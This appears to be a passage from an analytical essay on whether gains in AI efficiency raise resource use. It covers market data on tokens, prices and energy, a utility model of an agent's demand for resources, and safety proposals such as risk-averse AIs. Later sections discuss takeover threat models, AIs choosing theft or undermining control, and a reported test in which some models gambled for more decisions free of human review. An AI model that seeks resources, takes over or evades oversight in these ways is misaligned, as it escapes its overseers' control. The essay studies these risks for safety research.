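Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013) made the best-known case against backfire in *The rebound effect is overplayed*, published in *Nature*. They argued that rebound is real but had become "a distraction" from the benefits of energy efficiency. They estimated that people's behaviour cancels 5–30% of the expected saving, and that the total rebound is no more than 60% once effects across the economy are included.

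According to Stern, the 60% limit came from two modelling papers by Terry Barker and colleagues. One simulated a set of efficiency policies from the International Energy Agency and found a worldwide rebound of about 50% by 2030. Brockway and colleagues give that result particular weight because Barker's model takes its parameters from data and represents policies that governments might actually adopt.

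An upper limit of 60% now looks too low. It is close to the average of the simulations that Brockway and colleagues reviewed, so many of them exceed it, as do all the estimates from monthly data. Even if those estimates are too high, only a large correction would bring them all below 60%. But Lemoine's later estimate of 38% is well within the limit. *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, part I* (Heun et al., 2025) describes a continuing debate between those who argue that rebound is below 50% and those who argue that it is above.

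Gillingham and colleagues have a stronger case when they doubt that backfire is normal. The studies that find a rebound of about 100% cannot easily separate the effects of efficiency from other causes. Even if their estimates are right, most of them imply that efficiency leaves energy use roughly unchanged, which is bad for climate policy but falls short of Jevons's claim that use would rise. Clear cases of backfire are mostly local, as in Scotland's electricity exports, or confined to industries that can easily substitute energy for other inputs.

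Researchers disagree partly because they study different kinds of improvement. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) distinguishes efficiency gains that cost nothing from those that result from a particular policy. If a regulation forces a family to buy a more expensive refrigerator, the family has less to spend on everything else, and total energy use may fall by more than the refrigerator saves. Stern cites theoretical work by Don Fullerton and Chi Ta in which costly standards produce negative rebound for this reason. If someone invents a refrigerator that is both cheaper and more efficient, the family has more to spend. Jevons was writing about inventions that made power cheaper, so low estimates of rebound from costly regulations are not evidence against him.

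## What has happened as AI has become more efficient

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become cheaper to use much faster than steam engines or lamps did. People now use them far more, and AI companies are building enormous data centres. Growth in use does not by itself show that efficiency has raised the total consumption of any resource, although commentators often call these trends the Jevons paradox.

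### Tokens, money, chips and electricity

AI companies measure use in tokens, the short words or parts of longer words that a model processes. AI use also requires money, chips and the electricity to run them, and the amounts of each have grown at very different rates.

Token counts have grown fastest. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. It handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026. OpenRouter started from almost nothing, but Google reported similarly fast growth across its much larger business, from 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024 to 480 trillion a year later.

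Spending has also grown quickly. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Electricity use has grown much more slowly. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

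| Measure | What it covers | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | OpenRouter, 2024–2026 | About 35-fold |
| Money | Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold |
| Chips | Computing capacity of AI chips, to late 2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Electricity | All data centres, years up to 2024 | 1.12-fold |

The rows cover different companies and years, so dividing one by another would not give the energy used per token. Data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI, which is one reason their total electricity use has grown slowly. The figure for chips depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also includes chips' memory and the connections between them.

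Token counts are a poor guide to energy use because some tokens take much more computation than others. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy needed to write one token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, depending partly on the model, or 0.1 to 2 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. Prices can mislead too, because a company can charge less by accepting a smaller profit, which saves no energy. *Photons = Tokens* lists six causes of falling prices, two of which lower the cost in dollars without lowering energy use.

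Token counts do not track spending closely either. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 48% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of April 2026 but only 15% of the spending.

### Cheaper results and more expensive models

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls by a factor of about 13 each year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

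Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell somewhat more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, then estimated how the total price changed over time for models with similar scores. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left an improvement of about 3-fold a year.

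Estimates based on the price per token can be much larger. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell 1,000-fold in two years. But newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses twenty times as many tokens costs twice as much per answer.

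Running the newest models has not become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a new model on a benchmark stayed flat or rose between 2024 and 2025, and for some models a software engineering test cost thousands of dollars. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Google's price for its best model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations, while Anthropic's Fable 5 launched at $50, twice the price of its Opus 5.

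Buyers have taken much of the efficiency gain as better models and comparatively little as lower prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that on OpenRouter, the price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year, while the average price buyers paid fell by only 17%. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Prices for a given quality fell because new models offered more for the money and buyers switched to them. Car makers have similarly used better engines partly to build heavier and faster cars.

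### How strongly buyers respond to price

Efficiency gains can raise total computing through lower prices only if the price elasticity of demand for tokens is above one. This elasticity is hard to measure because better models both cost more and attract more users, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. In the best-known attempt, Demirer and colleagues got an elasticity of 0.55 when they simply compared models on the same day.

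To get around this, they compared companies that host the same open-weight models at different prices. Because each host offers the same model, differences in model quality cannot explain why one sells more. This comparison gave an elasticity of 1.08. Adjusting also for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11, with a margin of error that puts the plausible range at about 0.7 to 1.5.

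Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run, because their elasticity of 1.11 includes customers who merely switch hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day, and one cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 million. If 9 million of the extra tokens come from its rival, total sales rise by only 2 million, or 1%. The average price falls by about 5%, so the market's elasticity is only about 0.2. If the elasticity across the whole market were 1.11, there would be slight backfire, with a 1% gain in efficiency raising total computing by about 0.1%.

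Some of the switching was also automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose a host for the customer based partly on price. However, daily data don't capture slow responses. A company may take months to decide what to do with cheaper AI, and Demirer and colleagues say Jevons effects could still appear over longer periods.

The estimate has not held up well. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* repeats the analysis using detailed records from OpenRouter instead of figures from its public website. The two simpler comparisons give similar results, 0.45 and 1.17. But in the strictest comparison, hosts with higher prices sell slightly more, and the result is statistically indistinguishable from no response. There is therefore no reliable estimate of how buyers respond to price when choosing between hosts, let alone of how total demand responds.

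Other evidence suggests that how demand responds depends on the model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, since many companies will pay for the best model when a task matters. It also finds some sign of a Jevons effect for very cheap, fast models, which people began using for many more tasks. Demirer and colleagues saw a similar contrast in 2025 between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mostly took users from the previous version, and Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, which seemed to add to total use.

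### The discounts of summer 2026

A larger test came in July 2026, when OpenAI cut the prices of two versions of its GPT-5.6 model. On 30 July it cut the list price of Luna, the smallest version, by about 80%, to $1.20 per million tokens written, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It cut the price of Terra, the middle version, by 20% and left the price of Sol, the largest, unchanged. Customers on OpenRouter also got a 50% discount on Luna and Terra from 27 July to 14 August, so from 30 July to 14 August they paid about 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra than before.

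OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with the 19 days before it. Use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 11% for Sol. Luna's price had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level and Terra's to two-fifths, so total spending would have risen by about 40% on Luna and more than doubled on Terra. Those figures correspond to price elasticities of roughly 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

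These elasticities, like the estimates for hosts, are for particular products. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models, and most of the rest came from OpenAI's other models. A customer who moves a job from a rival's model to Luna adds to Luna's tokens but may use no more computing in total, and may use less if Luna is the smaller model.

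Use kept rising after the temporary discount ended. Over the next six days, customers used 38% more Luna and Terra tokens per day than during the discount, even though the price had about doubled. OpenRouter attributes this mostly to a few very large customers. A few weeks of data are weak evidence of how demand responds to price, because a handful of projects can affect use more than a doubling of the price does.

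The price cuts were also only partly a result of efficiency. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI attributed the lower list prices to making the models cheaper to run. The temporary discount was a promotion, so any extra computing customers used because of it did not result from an efficiency gain.

### More computing for the same task

Lower prices may also increase the amount of computing people use for each task. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue that as prices fall, companies redesign their AI agents to use much more computing. In their model, this makes total demand so responsive to price that cheaper computing leads to greater use, which they call a "structural Jevons paradox".

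In the earlier example of checking 1,000 contracts a day, reading each contract once takes 1,000 units of computing, or 100 after a tenfold gain in efficiency. But a company might now have one agent read each contract, several others look for different kinds of mistakes, and another settle their disagreements, for a total of 15 readings per contract. That would be backfire, since the company would use 1,500 units to check the same 1,000 contracts.

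A fixed number of tasks therefore limits total computing only if the computing per task is also limited. When heating a room, extra fuel soon stops being useful, but a company can keep paying for more checks as long as they catch enough mistakes to justify the cost.

Demirer and colleagues could be right about the short run and Zhang and Zhang about the long run, since companies don't redesign their software every time a price changes. But Zhang and Zhang supported their argument with theory and a simulation, which can show that an effect is possible but not that it has happened. They have since rewritten the paper with Qiqi Xu. The new version, dated December 2026, is mainly about how quickly AI models lose their value, and its title and abstract no longer mention the paradox.

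In the rewritten paper, Zhang and colleagues report that coding agents used an average of 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. We would expect this increase if the redesign argument is right, but they could not determine how much of it was a response to price. Developers may also have given the agents longer jobs because newer models could handle them.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) agrees that cheaper tokens lead people to buy deeper reasoning, but adds that the cost of an agent's mistakes does not fall with the price of tokens. These mistakes can be expensive when an agent signs contracts or moves money. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a $10,000 error, the expected loss is $100. Cutting the computing bill from $1 to 10 cents then lowers the full cost of the task by less than 1%, which gives people little reason to run more tasks. The earlier household studies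 found something similar with washing machines, where people's time was worth far more than the electricity.

The same risk can also raise the computing used for each task. If another $5 of checking would halve the chance of an error, it would save an expected $50, so the company should buy it. Expensive mistakes discourage companies from handing over more tasks but encourage them to check each one thoroughly. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's idea to automated checking, predicts that total use will rise only if there are many checks that people wanted but could not afford, and if human review and other costs do not dominate.

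Users can directly change how much computing a model does. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and developers can also cap the number of tokens. At Terra's price of $12 per million tokens written, a 2,000-token answer costs 2.4 cents and a 50,000-token answer costs 60 cents.

Google charged the same per token for two late-2026 models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, but the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that Argon uses fewer tokens per turn. The price of a token also varies widely between models. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 50 cents per million tokens written, a hundredth of the launch price of Fable 5. The choice of model and effort setting can therefore change the cost of a task by far more than a typical year's improvement in efficiency.

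### Why growth in use does not measure rebound

Working out an elasticity from the long-run trends doesn't give a credible number, because it means attributing all the growth in use to lower prices. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the number of tokens on OpenRouter rose about 14,000-fold and the average price that buyers paid fell by about 40%, which would imply an elasticity of about 19. Using the price of a given level of quality, which fell about 27-fold, would imply about 3. The rebound worked out from Jevons's figures for Scottish iron has the same problem of attributing all the growth to one cause.

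Models also got much better over the same period. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if two models have the same price and one is more capable by one standard deviation (a measure of how much models vary), the better model has about 15 times the share of use. Based on their estimate of how buyers respond to price, a model would have to be about 50 times cheaper to gain as much. These figures describe how buyers choose between models, and the response to price is uncertain because better models tend to cost more. But they suggest that people started using AI for tasks such as programming largely because it had become good enough.

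The distinction between a better model and a more efficient one is not always clear. A model that writes better programs with the same amount of computing is more efficient if quality counts as part of output. But when a model does something that no earlier model could do, there is no old cost to compare with the new one, and so no expected saving from which to calculate a rebound.

Growth in chips and electricity is even harder to interpret. Some of it comes from training new models, which happens before customers use them. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Companies also order chips and build data centres years ahead. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, describing the demand Amazon already has for 2028 as "striking". A data centre under construction reflects investors' expectations of demand,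 which may be wrong.

Chips are scarce at present, though, and Epoch AI says that demand exceeds supply. Suppose a company has customers waiting and all 10,000 of its chips are busy. New software then doubles the number of tokens each chip can produce. The company serves the waiting customers, its chips stay busy and its electricity use hardly changes, so rebound is close to 100% in the short run.

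The effect on total resource use depends on how many chips the company then buys. It might buy fewer because each one does more, or more because each one earns more. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes falling prices alongside rising use as consistent with a Jevons effect. That is true, but it is weak evidence, because the same pattern would appear if efficiency had reduced the demand for chips and better models had increased it by more.

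### People's demand and an AI's own goals

The market evidence shows that people have found many uses for AI as it has become better and cheaper, and that many of them switch quickly to a cheaper model. It shows no sign that overall demand for AI is close to saturation. Backfire is quite possible in these conditions, especially if companies keep redesigning their agents to do more work on each task, but nobody has yet separated the effect of efficiency from the effect of better models.

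All of these figures measure people's demand for computing, not an AI's own. Even an agent that uses 118,000 tokens on a request is doing a job someone gave it, under limits a developer or customer can set. It may have learned in training to reason for longer when that produces better answers, but this does not show that it would try to get more computing power once the job was done.

In a passage about its price cut that Willison quotes, OpenAI describes using GPT-5.6 Sol to make the model itself cheaper to run, by finding calculations that it could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. OpenAI had set the model this task, and an engineer would do the same work for a salary without wanting more electricity, so the example doesn't show that the model was pursuing what Bostrom calls technological perfection.

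To learn about an agent's own demand for computing, researchers would have to give it a fixed task, make computing cheaper for it and see whether it obtained more than the task required. Tests of whether models respect limited goals are closer to this experiment than any sales data. Without such evidence, researchers have to infer what an agent would do with greater efficiency from what it values, starting with how much it gains from each additional unit of output.

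## How the shape of an agent's goal sets its demand

A simple model shows how an agent's demand for resources depends on what it gains from further output. The model gives exact conditions under which greater efficiency raises or lowers that demand, though it doesn't describe any existing system.

### A model with one agent

Suppose an agent gets output Q = A × E from E units of resource, and each unit costs it c. The cost might be effort, delay or the risk of getting caught, and the model measures it on the same scale as the value of output. If U is the agent's utility function, the agent chooses E to make this as large as possible:

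U(A × E) − c × E

It keeps acquiring resources while the next unit adds more value than it costs. One more unit of resource produces A units of output, so the agent stops when:

A × value of one more unit of output = c

This condition determines how large a stock the agent wants, which Omohundro's rule for dividing up resources does not.

The answer depends on how quickly extra output loses value. Economists often use the function U = Q^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is the curvature. One more unit of output is then worth Q^(−ρ). If ρ is 0, extra output is always worth the same. If ρ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of Q, and doubling output halves the value of a further unit. If ρ is 2, doubling output cuts that value to a quarter. With this function the stopping rule is A × (A × E)^(−ρ) = c, which gives:

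E = A^((1−ρ)/ρ) × c^(−1/ρ)

When A rises by 1%, E changes by about (1/ρ − 1)%. In a market, energy use changes by (η − 1)%, which is the same formula with η = 1/ρ. Rebound for small gains is therefore 1/ρ, and backfire requires ρ below 1. The formulas match because the agent gives up c/A for each unit of output, just as a driver pays the price of fuel divided by the car's efficiency for each mile.

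| Curvature | Rebound for small gains | Resource use after efficiency doubles | Resource use after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 200% | Doubles | Rises tenfold |
| ρ = 1 (logarithmic utility) | 100% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| ρ = 2 | 50% | Falls 29% | Falls 68% |
| ρ = 5 | 20% | Falls 43% | Falls 84% |
| Fixed output target | 0% | Halves | Falls 90% |

Doubling an agent's efficiency has two opposite effects on the value of another unit of resource. Each unit produces twice as much, but so does the agent's existing stock, which makes further output worth less. When ρ is 1, the value of further output halves and the two effects cancel. When ρ is 0.5, that value falls by only 29%, so a unit of resource is worth 41% more than before and the agent acquires more resources. When ρ is 2, a unit of resource is worth half as much as before, and the agent cuts back.

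The agent in the last row of the table is like Jevons's household with a warm room, if the agent can be sure it has met its target.

### When extra output never loses value

When ρ is 0, utility is linear, meaning it rises in proportion to output, as it does for the agent that scores a point for every contract it checks. Each unit of resource is worth A points to this agent, however many it already has, so it takes every unit that costs less than A.

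An agent usually has to give up more for some units of energy than for others. Suppose it gives up 2 points for each of the first 100 units, 8 for each of the next 1,000, and 30 for each of the next 10,000. If the agent can check 5 contracts per unit, it uses only the first 100 units. At 10 contracts per unit it uses 1,100, and at 50 it uses all 11,100. Raising its efficiency tenfold, from 5 to 50 contracts per unit, therefore raises its energy use 111-fold. As long as the points given up for each unit stay the same, a gain in efficiency never leads a linear agent to use less energy.

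### Bounded and unbounded utility

Among utility functions with constant ρ, an efficiency gain never lowers demand if ρ is 1 or less, because utility then has no upper limit. When ρ is above 1, utility has an upper limit and the gain always lowers demand. With ρ at 2, for example, utility is −1/Q, where Q is output. It rises from −1 to −0.1 as output grows from 1 to 10, and to −0.01 at 100, but it never reaches zero.

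This suggests that giving an agent a bounded utility function would be enough to make it use less as it became more efficient. It would not. Consider the function U = 1 − e^(−Q), which can never exceed 1. The stopping rule becomes A × e^(−AE) = c, so once A exceeds c, demand is:

E = ln(A/c) ÷ A

Below that point even the first unit costs more than it is worth, and the agent uses nothing. With c at 1, the results are:

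| Efficiency (A) | Resources used (E) | Output (Q) | Share of maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 2.72 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.30 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.61 | 99% |

Demand rises with efficiency, A, until A reaches e × c, or about 2.72 here, and then falls. Doubling efficiency from 1.25 to 2.5 roughly doubles the agent's resource use. Doubling it from 2 to 4 leaves resource use unchanged, and doubling it from 10 to 20 cuts resource use by 35%. Fuel use in the town also rose and then fell as its lamps improved.

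Whether a small efficiency gain raises or lowers demand depends on the curvature at the agent's current output, which is the percentage by which the value of further output falls when output grows by 1%. The gain raises demand if the curvature is below 1 and lowers it if the curvature is above 1. For the earlier functions, the curvature is always ρ. For 1 − e^(−Q), it equals the output Q, so it is near zero when output is low and passes 1 when output does.

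An agent with unbounded utility can also demand less over a long range of rising efficiency. Suppose its utility is 1 − e^(−Q) + Q/10,000, which adds a small linear term. With c still at 1, its demand peaks at about 0.37 units as before and falls to 0.007 by the time A reaches 1,000. But when A reaches 10,000, the linear term alone makes every unit worth its cost, and the agent takes all it can get. Anyone who had watched its demand fall as its efficiency rose several hundredfold would probably have expected the fall to continue.

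All these results also depend on resources costing the agent something. If c were zero, even the agent with utility 1 − e^(−Q) would take everything available, because more output always adds a little utility. Bounded utility therefore differs from satiation, where further output adds none.

### Proposals to make resources matter less to an AI

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to have this kind of diminishing interest in resources. They first consider an AI that values paperclips linearly and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive than trying to take over. An AI for which extra resources quickly lose value would accept much less.

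They recommend the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth. This is the bounded function from the second table, and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses value. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. Spread over time, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day. They prefer this function to those with constant ρ partly because it always has an upper limit, and partly because the AI would not become more willing to gamble as it got richer.

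They also consider an AI with α at 0.000001, which would need an offer of about $3.94 million. It is close to indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it looks almost linear in small gambles. The demand of an agent that valued output this way would start to fall only once output passed 1/α, or a million units, a limit that small tests could easily miss.

Efficiency gains could also change α after training. Thornley and MacAskill expect that training an AI to be risk-averse about resources would change how it values whatever it ultimately wants, such as paperclips. If such an AI then learned to make twice as many paperclips per dollar, one dollar would matter to it as much as two did before, so α would double. That would make a takeover even less tempting, but a large enough gain could make the AI prefer stealing to earning money. With α at 0.01, the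 AI prefers a 51% chance of earning $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10. Above about 0.07 it prefers to steal, so an eightfold gain in efficiency would be enough to change its choice.

Another proposal is to fully satisfy whichever of an AI's preferences are cheap to satisfy. Mallen (2026), in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to score its work highly. Developers could give it the high score at almost no cost, as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. Once the AI had the score, it would have no use for more resources to satisfy that preference, however efficiently it could use them.

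Mallen's main worry is that the AI might also want other things. If 90% of its motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, then once the first part is satisfied, the ambitious part directs most of what the AI does. The tiny linear term in the earlier example has a similar effect. It makes almost no difference while the agent has more valuable uses for its output, but eventually it determines the agent's demand.

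Both proposals raise the question of whether a satisfied AI would stop working hard. Mallen thinks it might, and suggests testing for it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that diminishing utility doesn't imply diminishing motivation. The kind of utility function they use describes only which gambles an agent prefers. It can show that the agent would rather have a chance of going from $10 to $11 than the same chance of going from $1,000 to $1,001, but not how hard it would work for either dollar. They suggest training AIs to work equally hard whatever their wealth.

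That reply is convincing about utility functions, but it weakens any inference from risk aversion to low demand. In the demand model, the agent stops acquiring resources because it has to give something up to get them. An AI trained to ignore its own effort might have very little reason to stop, even if it refused every risky bet. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their risk-averse AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer. Their proposal is designed mainly to make an AI unwilling to risk a rebellion, and it would limit resource use most reliably where getting more resources was dangerous for the AI.

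### Whether current models have utility functions

The model assumes that an agent has a stable utility function, and researchers disagree about whether language models have one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that a utility function predicted models' choices more accurately as the models got larger. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

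*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) gave models a harder test using some of the same outcomes. It took 100 statements, wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable, and asked models to compare every version with 30 other statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of the comparison series, or 59% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%.

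The test is strict because one small reversal among seven versions counts as a failure. It also excluded statements that could be improved only by increasing a quantity, so it gives little direct evidence of whether models consistently prefer more of a resource. Still, fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices does not show that the model's new choices will follow it.

Tests with gambles come closer to measuring curvature. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models an even chance of winning half or one and a half times some amount of money, and found the certain payment that each model considered equally good. A model with linear utility would accept only the average. A model whose utility is logarithmic in the prize would accept 13.4% less than the average, and one with ρ at 2 would accept 25% less. The results can therefore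 be converted into approximate values of ρ:

| Model | Discount accepted at an average of $10 | Implied ρ | Discount accepted at an average of $10 million | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | 0 | About 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | 0.4 | About 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |

If these figures described the models' own goals, a small efficiency gain would increase all four models' demand for resources at low stakes and reduce it for three of them at high stakes. None of the models fits either function used above. Constant curvature would give the same ρ at every stake, while the function Thornley and MacAskill recommend would make ρ a million times larger at $10 million than at $10.

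There are good reasons not to read the figures that way. The conversion treats the prize as all the money the model has. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that an agent may refuse a gamble because it dislikes risk or has little use for more money, and their tests cannot separate the two. The money was also hypothetical, and a model may simply be giving what it considers sensible financial advice.

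A linear answer is also weak evidence of an unlimited appetite. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models look linear largely because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the highest. Older OpenAI models gave more nearly linear answers when they saw all the options together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. In one scenario, the models chose between a guaranteed share of decisions they could make without human review and a gamble with a higher average share. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash worked out the averages and took the gamble. Opus 5 turned down a gamble with a much higher average, writing that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake.

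Other experiments give different results. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), all twelve models were risk-averse when choosing between investments. The difference may be partly because the models had to answer in one token, which left no room for a written calculation. Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that models have stable risk attitudes of their own. Even if they do, those attitudes depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

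### Training a model's attitude to resources

Developers may be able to change a model's initial attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices followed the targets closely. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil the function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, with α at 0.01, in two Gemma models and two Qwen models. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character, gave it to one copy of each model as instructions, and trained another copy to respond in the same way without the instructions.

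The Gemma models learned to make almost the same choices as their instructed copies. The Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions, although the best of them did well when the researchers changed the format, for example by requiring the model to act through a software tool. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in one of these tests, turning down gambles that were worth taking under the target function.

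The training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Their answers to questions about seeking wealth changed little. This is what one would expect if a dislike of gambles and a desire for resources are separate traits, although the questionnaire measures what a model writes about wealth, which may differ from what it would do. A developer who wanted an agent to use fewer resources as it became more efficient would need to train and test for that directly.

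It is also uncertain how far such training would carry over to larger stakes. Thornley and MacAskill report that risk aversion learned from small gambles extends substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. But those gambles are hypothetical, and developers cannot safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world to see what it does. In a discussion of *Risk averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a co-author was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, but thought the chances were high enough to make it worth trying.

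## How technology makes resources cheaper to acquire and more useful

In the demand model so far, an agent's efficiency in using resources, A, has risen while its acquisition cost, c, has stayed the same. Better technology usually changes both. An agent that learned more about materials might build chips that do more work per unit of electricity, which raises A, and solar panels that take less effort to make, which lowers c. The steam engine did both in Jevons's Britain, because it got more work from each ton of coal and made coal easier to extract by pumping water out of the mines.

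In the model, a lower acquisition cost never reduces demand because, unlike a rise in A, it doesn't make the agent's existing stock more productive. Similarly, in Lemoine's figures for the US economy, efficiency gains in energy supply cause far more rebound than gains elsewhere.

### When both kinds of efficiency improve

With constant curvature ρ, demand is A^((1−ρ)/ρ) × c^(−1/ρ). If A rises k-fold and c falls to 1/k of its earlier level, demand changes by a factor of:

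k^((2−ρ)/ρ)

The table shows how many units an agent would want after tenfold improvements if it started with 100.

| Curvature | Better use only | Cheaper acquisition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| ρ = 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ρ = 2 | 32 | 316 | 100 |
| ρ = 3 | 22 | 215 | 46 |
| ρ = 5 | 16 | 158 | 25 |
| Fixed output target | 10 | 100 | 10 |

When acquisition and use improve equally, demand rises for any ρ below 2, rather than only below 1 as when use alone improves. An agent with ρ at 1.5 would want less than half as much of a resource after a tenfold gain in use alone, but more than twice as much if acquisition also became ten times cheaper. The threshold is higher still if acquisition improves faster than use. If acquisition costs fell a thousandfold while efficiency in use rose tenfold, demand would rise for any ρ below 4.

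Cheaper resources raise demand much less under the bounded function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend. With utility 1 − e^(−Q), demand is ln(A/c) ÷ A. If A starts at 10 and c at 1, making resources ten times more useful and ten times cheaper cuts demand by 70%, compared with 80% if they only become more useful. Making them another thousand times cheaper would then only double demand.

### Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition

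People often accumulate wealth for social reasons, such as status and influence. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would want more computing power than it needs to run itself even if it had no one to compete with. His argument applies at least to a singleton, which is an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the world alone.

A desert that is of little use to a farmer can be valuable to someone with cheap solar panels. Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything that serves its goal. It could run its own mind faster and for longer, create new lives, or build backups and defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's resources.

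Bostrom expects the agent to develop von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair themselves and build copies of themselves from material they find. Because those copies can make more copies, the agent could gradually colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching only one successful probe, provided nobody else lived there.

If expansion requires so few resources, it can be worthwhile even when the resources gained add very little value. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose goals concern only what happens on its home planet. It could still use distant matter to build computers that find better ways to run the planet, and then to build ever stronger defences around it. Each addition would help less than the last, but would also take fewer resources to acquire. Bostrom concludes that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a singleton to seek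 unlimited resources.

In the demand model, the argument holds only if c falls much faster than A rises. Self-reproducing probes make this plausible. The agent has to build only the first probe, and its copies do the remaining work, which could cut the cost of each extra unit by many powers of ten.

### What self-reproducing probes might cost

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how much energy it would take to send such probes to other galaxies. In one of their designs, the probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and use nuclear fusion to slow down. Launching two probes towards each of the 762 million galaxies within reach would take about six hours of the Sun's total output.

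That estimate assumes that the probe's self-copying part weighs 30 grams. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but they point out that an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a large structure. With a 500-ton replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, the same project would need 11,400 years of the Sun's output. That is about 17 million times the first estimate, but still small compared with the billions of years that a star shines.

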